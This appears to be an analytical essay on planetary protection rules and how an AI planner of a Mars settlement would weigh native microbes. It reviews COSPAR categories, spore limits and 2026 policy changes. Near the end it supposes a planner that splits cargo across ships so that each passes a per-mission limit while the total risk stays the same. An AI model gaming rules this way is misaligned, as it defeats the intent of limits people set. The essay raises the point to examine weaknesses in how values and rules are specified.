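# Simple alien life and human settlement: planetary protection as a test of the values given to expansionist AI

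## The question: an AI-planned settlement and a planet with microbes

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping Earth organisms off other worlds and possible alien organisms off Earth. Space agencies follow it largely for the sake of science, since researchers could mistake bacteria carried to Mars by a probe for Martian life. The practice developed around a modest number of robotic missions, which people planned by hand. Settlement would be much bigger, and artificial intelligence (AI) may do much of the planning. If an AI system in charge of a settlement finds a world whose only inhabitants are microbes, how should it weigh them against the people who want to live there? And how could anyone state the answer in a form the system would act on?

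Philosophers and space scientists have long argued about the worth of alien microbes, and AI researchers have argued about how to give machines values, but the two literatures barely overlap. An invented case helps to connect them.

### The aquifer

A group of space agencies tells an AI system to build a settlement on Mars that could survive if supply ships stopped coming. The system runs the survey craft, drills and construction robots while the settlers are still on Earth. It compares several hundred sites, and the best by a wide margin sits over an aquifer with enough salty water to provide drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel. When the robots drill there, the brine they bring up contains living cells. Tests rule out contamination from Earth, so the cells are native. Nobody knows whether they live anywhere else on Mars, or whether they share a distant ancestor with life on Earth.

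The system now has roughly five options:

- Proceed: pump the brine, filter out the cells and build on schedule.
- Build elsewhere: use the next-best site, which has only buried ice, and accept a settlement that is smaller, later and more expensive.
- Protect part of the aquifer: draw water at one end and leave the rest alone.
- Wait and study: stop drilling until biologists know what the cells are and how far they extend.
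- Ask: put the matter to people on Earth and do what they decide.

Most of these options are more complicated than they look. Protecting part of an aquifer works only if water does not flow between the parts, and the system would have to drill more holes to find out. A protected zone on the surface could also be contaminated from outside. *Blown Sand On Mars Can Spread Microbial Spores From Earth* (Cowing, 2026) reported experiments on a hardy bacterium whose spores may stay intact, so that wind-blown sand could spread them. Waiting has no natural end, because there is always more to learn. Asking leaves the problem to somebody else, and the system will ask only if it has already recognised the problem.

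Besides, by the time the system detects any life, its drill may already have carried Earth organisms down to it. To prevent this, existing contamination rules require engineers to clean the hardware before launch, when nobody yet knows what is at the destination.

### Why microbes

If the drill had broken into a sea full of animals like dolphins, the case would be hard in practice but fairly familiar in principle. Most moral theories give weight to creatures that can suffer, and an AI that had learned from human writing very likely would too. Intelligent aliens could also object, offer a trade or fight back. Microbes cannot do any of these things, and they have no nervous system and probably feel nothing. No one represents them either, so any protection they get has to come from the values that people gave the AI.

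Many biologists would probably speak up for the microbes, but mainly to protect their own research. A planner could meet many of their demands by storing frozen samples and sequencing all the microbes' genes. It could not meet all of them, because biologists can't study a living ecosystem from frozen samples, but the scientific case for leaving the aquifer alone would weaken as the data came in. Anyone who still wanted to leave it alone after that would need a reason other than its research value.

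Philosophers say that a thing has *instrumental value* when it is useful as a means to something else, as the microbes are to the biologists. It has *intrinsic value* when it is valuable in itself, whether or not anyone can use it. A being has *moral status* when it matters morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it and not merely damage it. It is coherent to think that something has intrinsic value but no moral status. For example, someone could think that nobody can wrong a bacterium, but that the end of the only living things on Mars would be a loss in itself, beyond the loss of what anyone would have learned from them.

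Both ideas appear in *Ethics and Space* (2013) by McLean, a bioethicist at Santa Clara University. She asks whether Martian microbes belong among the "ethically relevant stakeholders" in a plan to remake Mars, which is close to asking whether they have moral status. She also lists a principle of solidarity, on which people should value other forms of life for their own sake. The essay bases this principle on a Christian view of creation as good. Readers who do not share that view will want another argument, and so would the designers of an AI system meant to act for people of all faiths and none.

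The value of the settlement needs the same scrutiny, and it matters a great deal whether expansion is a means or an end. McLean quotes an example of each. The cosmologist Stephen Hawking wanted humans to spread into space because there are "too many accidents that can befall life on a single planet". Here expansion is a means to survival, and a second-best site over buried ice might serve nearly as well. The chemist Michael Mautner, on the other hand, holds that humans have "a moral obligation to plan for the propagation of life". On that view the spreading is itself what duty requires, and a habitable aquifer is just the sort of place to which the duty applies. (Whether a duty to spread life could justify replacing life that is already there is a further matter.)

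The first kind of expansion can also endanger the microbes. Expansion as a means to a limited end, such as one or two secure settlements, stops when that end is met. But if the end is unlimited, such as making human survival as certain as possible, each further settlement adds a little more certainty, so the system always has a reason to build the next one.

*Value specification* means stating what an AI system should pursue and respect, whether by formula, written guidance or training. The aquifer would pose problems for all three. A formula that scores plans by how many people they house, how soon and at what cost gives microbes no weight. Written guidance such as "avoid needless environmental damage" does better, but the system would still have to decide whether brine containing cells counts as an environment and how much need justifies damaging it. Training on human examples might well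 make things worse, because people routinely chlorinate drinking water to kill bacteria, with general approval, and the system could learn to treat the aquifer the same way.

### Is there anything out there?

The case is hypothetical, as far as anyone knows. As of late September 2026, nobody had established whether extraterrestrial life exists. Nautilus' *One of Saturn’s Moons Could Support Life* (2026), an otherwise hopeful article, acknowledged this.

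The best hint comes from Mars. In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover, which has been exploring an ancient lake and river system in Jezero Crater since 2021, reached a rock about a metre long that the team nicknamed Cheyava Falls. The rover's instruments found two iron-rich minerals, vivianite and greigite, in spots on the rock. On Earth, vivianite often occurs around decaying organic matter, and some microbes produce greigite. On Mars, the two minerals seem to have formed as electrons passed between the sediment and organic material, and microbes can get energy from this kind of reaction.

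After a year of scrutiny, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, announced the result. JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) defines a potential biosignature as something that might have a biological origin but needs more study before anyone can conclude whether life was present. The same minerals can form without life through sustained heat, acidic conditions, or the help of organic compounds. The rocks show no sign of heat or acid, but scientists don't know whether the organic compounds in them could have driven the reaction at low temperature. The project scientist, Katie Stack Morgan, called the explanations that don't involve life less likely but added that "we cannot rule them out".

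In June 2026 a second study reported large, complex carbon molecules in Cheyava Falls and in another mudstone from the same outcrop, according to Eos' *Perseverance Spots Organic Matter on Mars*. On Earth such material sometimes surrounds microbial fossils, but it also forms when hot water alters rock, and many meteorites contain it. Adrian Broz, a co-author of the study, told Eos that the overlap with the earlier find strengthens the case for a biosignature. It may, but only modestly, because the non-living explanation that remains open also requires organic compounds at the site.

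Broz thinks settling the matter will require a sample back on Earth, which could take a long time. Perseverance has already drilled a core from the rock, but NASA abandoned its plan to retrieve the rover's samples after the estimated cost reached $11 billion (Smith, 2026, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*). A new NASA team starts work in January 2027 and aims to make recommendations by the end of that year. Under the old plan, the samples would have arrived in 2040 (David, 2026, *NASA’s New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*). China plans to launch its own mission, Tianwen-3, in 2028 and return Martian material to Earth in 2031, but it will not bring back the core from Cheyava Falls.

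Even if microbes made the spots, those microbes would have lived billions of years ago. The aquifer case requires cells living in liquid water today, and Perseverance has found nothing that bears directly on that.

The icy moons have liquid water today. Saturn's moon Enceladus has a salty ocean under its frozen crust and sprays some of it into space as ice grains. JPL's *NASA Cassini Study Finds Organics Fresh From Ocean of Enceladus* describes a new analysis of grains that the Cassini spacecraft flew through years ago, only 21 kilometres above the surface. The analysis found organic compounds that had not been detected there before. Cassini had already found organic molecules in one of Saturn's rings, but long exposure to space might have produced those. ESA's *Cassini proves complex chemistry in Enceladus ocean* explains that the new ones came from the ocean itself. According to ESA, Enceladus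 now meets all the conditions for a habitable environment: liquid water, a source of energy, the right chemical elements and complex organic molecules.

LMU Munich's *Life on Saturn’s moon would be possible* (2026) reports laboratory experiments showing that certain microorganisms could survive in the ocean of Enceladus, although its water is about as corrosive as pipe cleaner. Life can survive in a place more easily than it can begin there, so the result is little evidence of whether life ever began on Enceladus. It does suggest that Earth microbes might take hold there and contaminate the moon.

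Jupiter's moon Europa is a candidate for much the same reason. Magnetic measurements by the Galileo spacecraft in the 1990s point to a salty ocean beneath its ice. No spacecraft has yet sampled that ocean, so the chemical evidence is weaker than for Enceladus.

### What AI does in space now

The other half of the case, an AI that plans the settlement, is also well ahead of current practice, but on 8 and 10 December 2025 Perseverance made the first AI-planned drives on another world. Human drivers had planned rover routes for 28 years, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They mark out a route in waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send it to the rover, because the signal delay makes live steering impossible. For these two drives, Anthropic's model Claude planned the route. It used orbital images and slope data, identified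 hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path. The rover covered 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the method. The engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the route out of ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language. The engineers ran the result through a simulation with more than 500,000 variables and made only minor changes. For example, they adjusted the route at one narrow corridor because ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side. They expect the method to halve route-planning time.

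This careful work is possible because the plan is small. A few engineers can check 456 metres of driving and notice what the model's data left out, but they could not check every step of a plan for a town in the same way. The data used to plan a town might also leave out something more serious than a sand ripple.

Distance also makes it harder to check with Earth. A signal took about twenty minutes to reach Mars at the time of the drives, which is short enough to ask Earth about an aquifer. In the outer solar system the delay could be hours, and Anthropic looks forward to probes that one day explore the oceans of moons like Europa "without waiting for human input". Even from the nearest star, asking Earth a question and getting an answer would take more than eight years.

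Richards, Cernev and colleagues (2023), in *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*, expect machines to do most of the heavy work of settlement. They note that the Curiosity rover can already choose its own rock targets for analysis, and they foresee "artificial astronauts" that mine, build and eventually terraform planets (remake them to suit life from Earth). Discussing the difficulty of aligning an AI's goals with human ones, they come about as close to the aquifer case as anything in print, remarking that a team of such machines could face moral dilemmas if terraforming meant extinguishing indigenous life.

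They give it one sentence and do not say how the machines should choose. They propose more human involvement when a system meets new options, or a moral dilemma between the success of the mission and human safety. They also propose hard limits on autonomy wherever the outcome could be lethal, as with life-support equipment and military systems. The aquifer might not trigger any of these safeguards. Pumping the brine endangers no human being, and a system that gives microbes no weight would not detect a dilemma and could simply filter them out of the water.

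## How planetary protection rules work

Space agencies already follow contamination rules that cover, for example, how clean a drill should be. They would presumably give these rules to an AI system planning a Mars settlement, along with their other engineering standards. Most of the rules are numerical, so the system could apply them fairly mechanically, but they all derive from one vague phrase in a treaty.

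### From the treaty to a policy

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to explore the Moon and other celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination". *Forward contamination* occurs when a mission carries Earth organisms or organic material to another world. The article also covers *backward contamination*, in which material from elsewhere harms Earth's environment. It does not define "harmful" or set any limit on contamination. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its agencies and companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and supervise the companies. The treaty would therefore apply, through the licensing government, to a private firm building a town on Mars.

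The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains a planetary protection policy that turns the phrase into guidelines engineers can use. The current version is COSPAR (2026), published in January. The policy is voluntary and has no legal force of its own. COSPAR asks missions to share their plans before launch and report afterwards, but it cannot punish those that refuse.

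In practice, space agencies adopt their own binding rules. ESA's *Planetary Protection* explains that the agency acts for member states that have all joined the treaty, so its missions must meet those states' obligations under Article IX. It adds that ESA has adopted a policy that complies with COSPAR's. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) lists NASA's procedural requirements and technical standards.

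COSPAR gives the policy two objectives. Missions must not compromise research into the origin and evolution of life, or into the chemistry that precedes it, and they must not endanger the Earth with material they bring back. On the outward journey, contamination is therefore "harmful" when it would spoil research. Some critics consider protecting research too narrow an aim.

### Five categories

COSPAR assigns each mission to a category based mainly on which body it is going to and whether it will fly past, orbit, land or return to Earth. The category determines which controls apply.

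| Category | Missions | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io or certain asteroids | Almost none |
| II | Missions to the Moon, Venus, comets or the giant planets, where contamination has only a remote chance of spoiling research | Paperwork, plus a list of organic materials for lunar landers |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and icy worlds | Limits on the chance of a crash or on the microbes aboard; assembly in a cleanroom |
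| IV | Landers on Mars and icy worlds | Limits on the microbes aboard, with laboratory tests to count them and sterilisation of some parts |
| V | Any mission that brings samples back | The controls for the outward journey and, if the body might have life, sealed containment on the way home |

Even for a space telescope in Category I, ESA checks that neither the spacecraft nor its launcher is likely to hit Mars by accident.

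An orbiter in Category III can comply in two ways. Its operators can show that it has at most a 1% chance of hitting Mars in the first 20 years after launch, and at most a 5% chance in the following 30. Otherwise they can make it as clean as a lander, so that a crash matters less and the orbiter meets the rule even if nobody can control where it comes down. ESA used the first method for its Trace Gas Orbiter, showing that the chance of an impact was below 1%. NASA relied on cleanliness for its MAVEN orbiter, which looks prudent in hindsight because it lost contact with MAVEN in December 2025 and was still trying to restore it the following January.

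COSPAR is most cautious about missions returning to Earth, and treats the Earth's safety as the highest priority in exploring Mars. ESA designed an orbiter to bring Martian samples back. It had to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of releasing even a single unsterilised particle 50 nanometres or more across into the Earth's biosphere in the first hundred years after leaving Mars. If a mission team loses confidence in the sample container and cannot sterilise the contents, COSPAR advises abandoning the sample in space.

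### The figures for Mars

Rules for Mars landers are based on *bioburden*, the number of living microbes on a spacecraft as measured by a fixed laboratory test. Technicians swab or wipe the hardware, heat what they collect to 80°C for 15 minutes, and keep it on a standard nutrient jelly at 32°C for 72 hours. Then they count what grows. The heat kills most active cells, so the survivors are mainly spores, the dormant form that lets some bacteria survive harsh conditions. NASA chose spores as the indicator in the 1960s, while preparing its Viking landers, because they are hard to kill. A treatment that destroys them has probably destroyed most other microbes too.

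An ordinary lander, one that is not looking for living organisms, may carry:

- an average of at most 300 spores per square metre
- at most 300,000 spores on its surfaces
- at most 500,000 spores in all, including those trapped between bolted parts or sealed inside materials such as paint, glue and foam.

The limit drops to 30 surface spores for a lander that is searching for living things. The team can clean the whole lander to this level, or only the parts that collect, handle and analyse samples if it protects those parts from recontamination. Engineers start with hardware that already meets the 300,000 limit, apply a treatment known to kill at least 9,999 in every 10,000 spores, and calculate how many remain rather than counting them. On ESA's Rosalind Franklin rover, which will drill for signs of life, the innermost sample-handling zone has a limit of 0.03 spores per square metre, a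 ten-thousandth of the ordinary density.

The same limit of 30 applies to a lander entering a *special region*, meaning a place where Earth organisms would be likely to multiply or where Martian organisms might well be living. COSPAR puts a place in the first group if it is warmer than -28°C and, at the same time, has a *water activity* above 0.5. Water activity measures how much of the water in a material is available to living things. Pure water has a value of 1, and dissolved salt lowers it. COSPAR has so far not identified any special region on the basis of possible Martian life.

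The aquifer in the invented case would be a special region if its brine were warm enough and not too salty. The robots would then need drills sterilised to the 30-spore level before they broke through to it. If the brine were outside those limits, only evidence of native life would make the aquifer a special region, and the robots might not get that evidence until they had drilled.

Both limits include a safety margin. In 2006 the coldest growth on record was at -15°C, and experts set the limit at -20°C. By 2015 the record had fallen only to -18°C, but the limit had dropped to -28°C, as Doran and Olson-Francis recount in *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment*. The water limit looks less secure. It has stayed at 0.5 while the record for growth has fallen from 0.62 to 0.585, and in 2026 researchers working with simulated Martian soil found that DNA accumulated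 at a water activity of 0.34 or perhaps lower, which is consistent with microbes multiplying. If other laboratories confirm that the microbes were multiplying, the water limit will have no margin left. That might make little practical difference on the surface of Mars, where, according to the same researchers, enough warmth and enough available water never occur together today.

These rules apply for a limited time, called the *period of biological exploration*, during which a world is kept in its native state so that scientists can first search it for life. For Mars, the period lasts 50 years from the launch of each spacecraft, though a general clause of the policy counts from arrival instead. In the early 1960s the period was set at 20 years, because planners expected about a hundred missions to Mars in that time. It later became a rolling 50 years.

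### The figures for icy worlds

COSPAR's main change in January 2026 was to bring Europa, Enceladus and similar bodies under one set of rules. It now defines an *icy world* as a body with an outer layer of mostly water ice and enough mass for its gravity to have made it nearly round. Titan, Ganymede, Pluto and the dwarf planet Ceres qualify.

The period of biological exploration for these worlds is 1,000 years, counted from the start of this century. COSPAR says the period differs from the one for Mars because it expects missions to visit these worlds less often. If a spacecraft visits Enceladus only once in several decades, scientists will need a long time to do a first search.

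The team for an orbiter or lander must also show that the spacecraft has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance, over the whole period, of introducing a living Earth organism into any part of the moon warmer than -28°C. Since one organism in the wrong place counts as a failure, the team must find out which species live in the assembly rooms and which of them could survive the journey and multiply in the moon's interior, as well as count spores.

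Temperature alone is enough here because ice at -28°C has a water activity well above 0.5, so the cold stops growth. The earlier rules treated liquid water as the warning sign, but some brines stay liquid below -40°C and are far too salty for any life from Earth.

Missions to icy worlds fall into Category III or IV unless the team can show that no part of the spacecraft is likely to reach a warm enough layer in time. The team for ESA's JUICE mission showed this for Ganymede with an analysis that found the descent through the ice would take at least 7,000 years. COSPAR doubts that anyone could show the same for Europa or Enceladus, since both may have water close to the surface.

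Where the policy gives no specific figure, the chance of contaminating a body during its period of biological exploration should be no more than 1 in 1,000. This default limit is ten times the limit for icy worlds.

### Calculating the chance of contamination

COSPAR's spore limits for Mars also descend from a probability. They grew out of repeated attempts to keep the chance of contamination to 1 in 10,000. The method dates from the Viking programme and owes a good deal to the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman. Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026), in *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework*, give the Viking version of the formula:

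P<sub>c</sub> = Σ N<sub>0</sub> × P<sub>s</sub> × P<sub>r</sub> × P<sub>g</sub>

Here P<sub>c</sub> is the probability of contaminating Mars and N<sub>0</sub> is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation. P<sub>s</sub> is the chance that a given organism survives sterilisation, P<sub>r</sub> the chance that it gets out of the spacecraft, and P<sub>g</sub> the chance that it then grows. The Σ means that engineers multiply these terms separately for each group of microbes and add the results.

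An invented mission shows how it works. Suppose that a lander leaves Earth after cleaning with 300,000 spores, the most that its surfaces may carry. One spore in 100 survives the flight and the landing. Of the survivors, one in 1,000 reaches a habitable spot, and a spore that gets there has a 1 in 100,000 chance of growing. The chain is a little different from Viking's, because it starts after sterilisation and splits up the later steps, but the principle is the same:

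300,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.00001 = 0.00003

So 3,000 spores survive, about three of them reach somewhere habitable, and the chance that any of the three grows is roughly 1 in 33,000. The mission meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 with some room to spare. (Strictly speaking, the product is the average number of spores that take hold. With numbers this small it is almost identical to the probability that at least one does, and it can never be the smaller of the two.)

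If the chance of growth were really 1 in 10,000, the result would be 0.0003, and the same spacecraft would fail, though it would still pass the general default of 1 in 1,000. An error in any factor changes the result by the same proportion, and some factors are known much better than others. Technicians can test the spacecraft for spores before launch, but they can't measure how likely a spore is to grow in a patch of Martian ground that nobody has visited.

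NASA divides the work for icy worlds in much the same way. The engineers building a spacecraft estimate what they control, such as its reliability, its trajectory and how thoroughly they clean it. NASA's scientists estimate how material moves through the ice after the spacecraft reaches the surface, and whether microbes could survive and multiply below.

Researchers are studying the uncertain factors. Astrobiology's *Committee on Planetary Protection (CoPP) (Virtual Meeting June 1-2, 2026)* describes a meeting to identify and rank the gaps in what scientists know about survival and growth on Mars. On transport, Cowing's (2026) *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface* announces a study which found that spores spreading from a landed spacecraft are unlikely to contaminate samples later taken to look for life. This is compatible with the blown-sand experiments,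 since a spore may stay intact on the wind and still be very unlikely to end up in the soil that a later mission samples.

### The changes of 2026

The pressure to change the Mars rules comes largely from plans to send people. A human body carries far more microbes than any lander is allowed to carry, and COSPAR accepts that nobody could specify them all at launch or keep everything a crew does inside sealed systems. It still insists that the goals of planetary protection should not be relaxed for crewed missions, but it has not set numerical limits for them. In NASA's slides comparing robotic and crewed missions, the crewed column reads "TBD" (to be determined). NASA has cancelled its directive on crewed missions to Mars.

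Large robotic missions also have trouble meeting the limits. A spacecraft with 300 spores on every square metre reaches its total surface limit of 300,000 spores at 1,000 square metres. In January 2026, NASA told COSPAR's panel that the present limits do not suit robotic craft with more than 1,500 square metres of surface, crewed missions, or missions that use local materials. A settlement would fall into all three categories. NASA asked for a framework that sets the level of safety a mission must achieve but leaves the method to mission planners.

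Before 2026, the National Academies had looked, at NASA's request, for parts of Mars where robotic landers might safely carry more spores. Efforts to relax the limits sped up in 2026.

On 28 August, NASA (2026) invited experts to join a team called M-FORCE (Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation). The team will review the assumptions behind the contamination calculation, using more than 60 years of data. The review includes the chances of release, survival and growth, the models of weather and surface transport, and whether the cleaning practices inherited from Viking work well enough. NASA gave the team three months, from September to November, and promised to publish the final report.

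A month later, NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman issued a directive, reproduced in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026). It orders an immediate return to a baseline limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission and calls for quantitative modelling in place of detailed bioburden rules. Missions actively looking for life keep their existing requirements. The planetary protection officer is to review the rules for every body NASA explores and deliver recommendations by December 2026.

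Isaacman also says that COSPAR chose the 1-in-10,000 figure in the 1960s simply because dry-heat sterilisation could not do better at the time. NASA's own timeline confirms the date, 1964, but not the reason, and the directive cites no document for it. If he is right, the figure was based on the limits of sterilisation in 1964, not on a judgement about how much risk to Mars would be acceptable. That is some reason to reconsider the number, but not evidence that it should be higher or lower. The directive is also unclear about which way the number should move. It states that NASA's objective is to "further reduce this threshold", which taken literally would make the rule stricter, although the rest of the document is about exploring faster.

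His other historical argument is weaker. The directive describes NASA as "operating at the close of the original 50-year" period of biological exploration, implying that the time for strict protection is running out. But COSPAR's period is a rolling one with no such end. Measured by missions, the first search for life also has a long way to go. Doran and Olson-Francis note that planners first expected a hundred missions, whereas more than 60 have set out for Mars, about 24 have got as far as its vicinity, and only ten have made a soft landing.

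On 29 September, after a year of consultation, the COSPAR panel responsible for the policy endorsed a change of its own. According to Cowing (2026), in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*, the change would keep the existing spore limits as one route for Mars missions and add a second. A mission taking the new route would model the ways it might contaminate Mars and show that the probability of contamination stays at or below 1 in 10,000 over the 50-year period.

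Each spore on the invented lander has a 1 in 10 billion chance of taking hold, so the lander could carry a million of them and still meet the 1 in 10,000 limit exactly. That is more than three times what the present surface limit allows. The lander could carry ten million spores if the modellers decided that growth was ten times less likely, but only 100,000 if they decided it was ten times more likely, which would make the new route stricter than the old one. The modellers' estimates would largely determine how many spores a lander could carry, so it matters a good deal who makes and checks them.

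The limit also applies to each mission separately. If the risks were independent, a hundred missions that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars would together have about a 1% chance of doing so. Ten thousand such missions, a conceivable number for a growing settlement, would raise the chance to about 63%.

None of this was final according to the latest public information. The panel's proposal still needed approval from COSPAR's governing Bureau. The previous revision took a month to go from proposal to approval, but COSPAR's policy page still showed the January version in early November. M-FORCE met in Cleveland in October with eight outside members, including microbiologists, a planetary scientist and a law professor. Its findings were due to reach Isaacman "in the coming weeks", as Cowing (2026) reported in *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*, and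 NASA would release them once he or his staff approved them. As of 5 December 2026, neither the team's report nor the recommendations due in December seem to have been published.

### What compliance costs

People who argue for looser rules cite both speed and money. To estimate how much the rules cost, Silvio Sinibaldi, ESA's planetary protection officer, and his colleagues reviewed the records of missions in all five categories and interviewed the teams. They included the costs of laboratories and cleanrooms, staff, consumables such as swabs and garments, and changes to the design or operation of the spacecraft.

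*Testing the hypothesis* (Sinibaldi, 2026) found hardly any extra cost for Categories I and II. JUICE, which has to avoid contaminating Europa and Ganymede, spent well below 1% of its budget on tasks purely for planetary protection. Many of the measures that protect those moons were needed anyway for the spacecraft to survive Jupiter's radiation. Compliance cost the most for Mars landers, at up to about 5% of the total.

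More than half of that 5% went on facilities and developing new methods, so the first mission bears a disproportionate share of the cost. For Beagle 2, the British-led lander of 2003, facilities may have taken 10 to 15% of the budget. Its cleanroom was later decommissioned because it was too small for work on the next rover. The remaining cost is mainly for laboratory work. Rosalind Franklin needed about 12,205 spore tests, and about nine planetary protection engineers and five laboratory technicians supported the mission during its development.

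Sinibaldi concludes that planetary protection does not drive the cost of a mission and costs less than a scientific instrument. This conclusion calls for some caution, because ESA's contracts prevented him from publishing absolute sums, so outsiders cannot check the percentages, and he runs the programme whose costs he was assessing. The accounting is also generous in one respect, since a rover that looks for traces of life has to be extremely clean anyway, and its scientists would pay for much of the cleaning even without the rules. The costs also leave out the value of places that missions avoid because sterilising the spacecraft would be too expensive.

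Still, a figure of 5% makes it hard to argue that the present rules keep robots from exploring Mars. The main difficulty with a settlement is that people cannot be sterilised, however much is spent on swabs and cleanrooms.

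## What the rules protect and what they leave out

All these limits serve COSPAR's two objectives, protecting research and protecting the Earth. Neither objective includes the good of any alien organism. If the policy gives an AI planner any reason to spare the cells in the aquifer, that reason must be in the detailed clauses.

### Alien organisms in the policy

A few clauses come close to protecting alien life for its own sake. COSPAR treats any part of Mars that probably contains living Martian organisms as a special region, where the strictest spore limit applies. But the stated purpose of its biological controls is to avoid contamination that might harm future research, so the limit is there to protect scientific evidence. The mission categories also reflect research value, so a world of no direct interest to people studying the origin of life gets almost no protection.

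COSPAR's most direct instruction about a living alien organism concerns samples brought to Earth. If a laboratory finds something in a sample that replicates and did not come from Earth, it should keep the sample contained unless the sample is sterilised. Letting the laboratory kill the organism makes sense as a way to protect the Earth, but no clause deals with what a mission owes to organisms in the place where they live.

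COSPAR also defines the probability of contamination as only the chance of introducing unwanted material from the spacecraft, so perfectly sterile pumps could drain the whole aquifer with a contamination probability of zero. A biologist could object that this compromises research, contrary to the first objective, but only until biologists had enough data. After that, the policy would give the planner no further reason to stop.

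### Protection ends with the first search

The period of biological exploration covers only the first search for life, and COSPAR has no clause about what happens afterwards.

The 50-year period for Mars restarts with each launch, but each mission counts only the contamination it might cause within its own 50 years. If a habitat stayed sealed for 50 years and began to leak in year 60, contamination from the leak would not count. This hardly matters for a small lander, but people would expect a settlement to last for centuries.

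The length of the period depends on how often COSPAR expects missions to visit. Doran and Olson-Francis counted how few have reached Mars, and they ask whether the 50 years need revising. The same reasoning would shorten the period if traffic increased, and an AI-run programme could conceivably take only a few years to fly the hundred missions that planners originally had in mind. Shortening the period is reasonable if the aim is to finish a search, since more missions finish it sooner. It makes no sense as protection for microbes, because they would lose protection sooner as traffic grew.

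### The spore test and the limits of Earth life

The standard test counts only microbes that grow best at moderate temperatures, use oxygen and feed on organic matter. Mars is cold and its air contains almost no oxygen, so the test could miss the organisms best suited to a Martian brine. The spore count is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about, and it works as long as the cleaning that kills spores also kills nearly everything else.

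The philosopher Persson (2021) gives some reasons for doubt in *The Axiological Dimension of Planetary Protection*. Cleanrooms strongly select for microbes that can survive the cleaning. He cites a study of microbes from the Mars Science Laboratory, the spacecraft that carried the Curiosity rover. Several resisted more than one kind of stress, and a few could draw energy from chemicals found on Mars. COSPAR's newer rules for icy worlds address this better because they require teams to identify the species that could grow at the destination.

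The limits for temperature and water are based on where Earth organisms can multiply. That makes them appropriate for assessing contamination risk, but they can't show whether a place already has life of its own. COSPAR acknowledges that an environment hostile to all known biology might still have native life.

Saturn's moon Titan is a good example of what the rules leave out. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (Likavčan, 2025) mentions the hypothesis that organisms there might use liquid methane instead of water. COSPAR cites an analysis supporting Category II, which requires little more than paperwork, for NASA's Dragonfly mission to Titan. Such an analysis considers only layers warmer than -28°C. Titan's methane lakes are far colder, so it would not consider anything living in them. Earth microbes would not grow in the lakes either, which removes the usual threat,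 but a settlement could also do damage through heat, exhaust or digging, which the spore limits do not cover.

### Crews

COSPAR holds crewed missions to the same goals as robotic ones, but accepts that the systems on crewed missions cannot be fully closed and gives no figure for acceptable leakage. NASA's (2026) slides for COSPAR's panel have a question mark in place of a target probability for crews.

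*Final Report of the COSPAR Planetary Protection Knowledge Gaps* (Spry, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of COSPAR workshops on what scientists still need to find out before people go to Mars. The policy published 18 months later still has no limits for crews. NASA's M-FORCE team may not supply them either. According to *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* (Cowing, 2026), its brief concentrates on orbiters and on landers that are not looking for life.

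COSPAR sets procedures for crewed missions instead of limits. Robots should evaluate any unfamiliar site before a crew goes there, and one crew member should take charge of planetary protection. In the invented case, the AI system's own robots would do the evaluating. COSPAR does not specify which results would keep the crew away, so the system could find living cells, report them and continue with the settlement.

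*Space Research Ethics* goes further and argues that the plans for Mars become obsolete as soon as an astronaut walks on the planet. That seems too strong, because microbes that escape from an airlock may die in the soil outside, and a base in one region might never affect an aquifer thousands of kilometres away. But COSPAR does not yet have a rule that distinguishes contamination around a base from contamination of the whole planet.

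### Fleets

The proposed limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to each Mars mission, as Cowing reported, and nothing in the proposal limits the total. If each landing has a probability p of contaminating the planet and the risks are independent, all N landings avoid contamination with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The chance that at least one of them contaminates it is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

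With p at 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Landings | Chance of at least one contamination |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

For a space agency that lands on Mars a few times a decade, a limit on contamination per mission differs little from a limit for the whole planet. An AI system supplying a town might launch thousands of times. Even if every launch passed its own review, together they would probably contaminate the planet, though no one had decided that this was acceptable.

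The limit also rewards splitting up cargo. On the invented lander, each spore had a 1 in 10 billion chance of taking hold. A large cargo ship carrying ten million such spores would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating Mars, which would exceed the limit. Ten smaller ships with a million spores each would all pass, although the total risk is the same. A planner instructed only to keep each mission within the limit would choose the ten ships, even with no intention to cheat.

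Independence is a strong assumption, because the missions in a fleet share cleanrooms, designs and estimates. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that Earth microbes can grow on Mars at all. If they can, each landing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating the planet, and if they can't, it has none. Each landing's overall chance is still 1 in 10,000, so every mission complies. The chance of contamination after 10,000 landings is about 10%, rather than the 63% under independence, but contamination is practically certain if Earth microbes can grow there. Most of the risk then depends on one fact about Mars, which the planner could investigate before launching the fleet.

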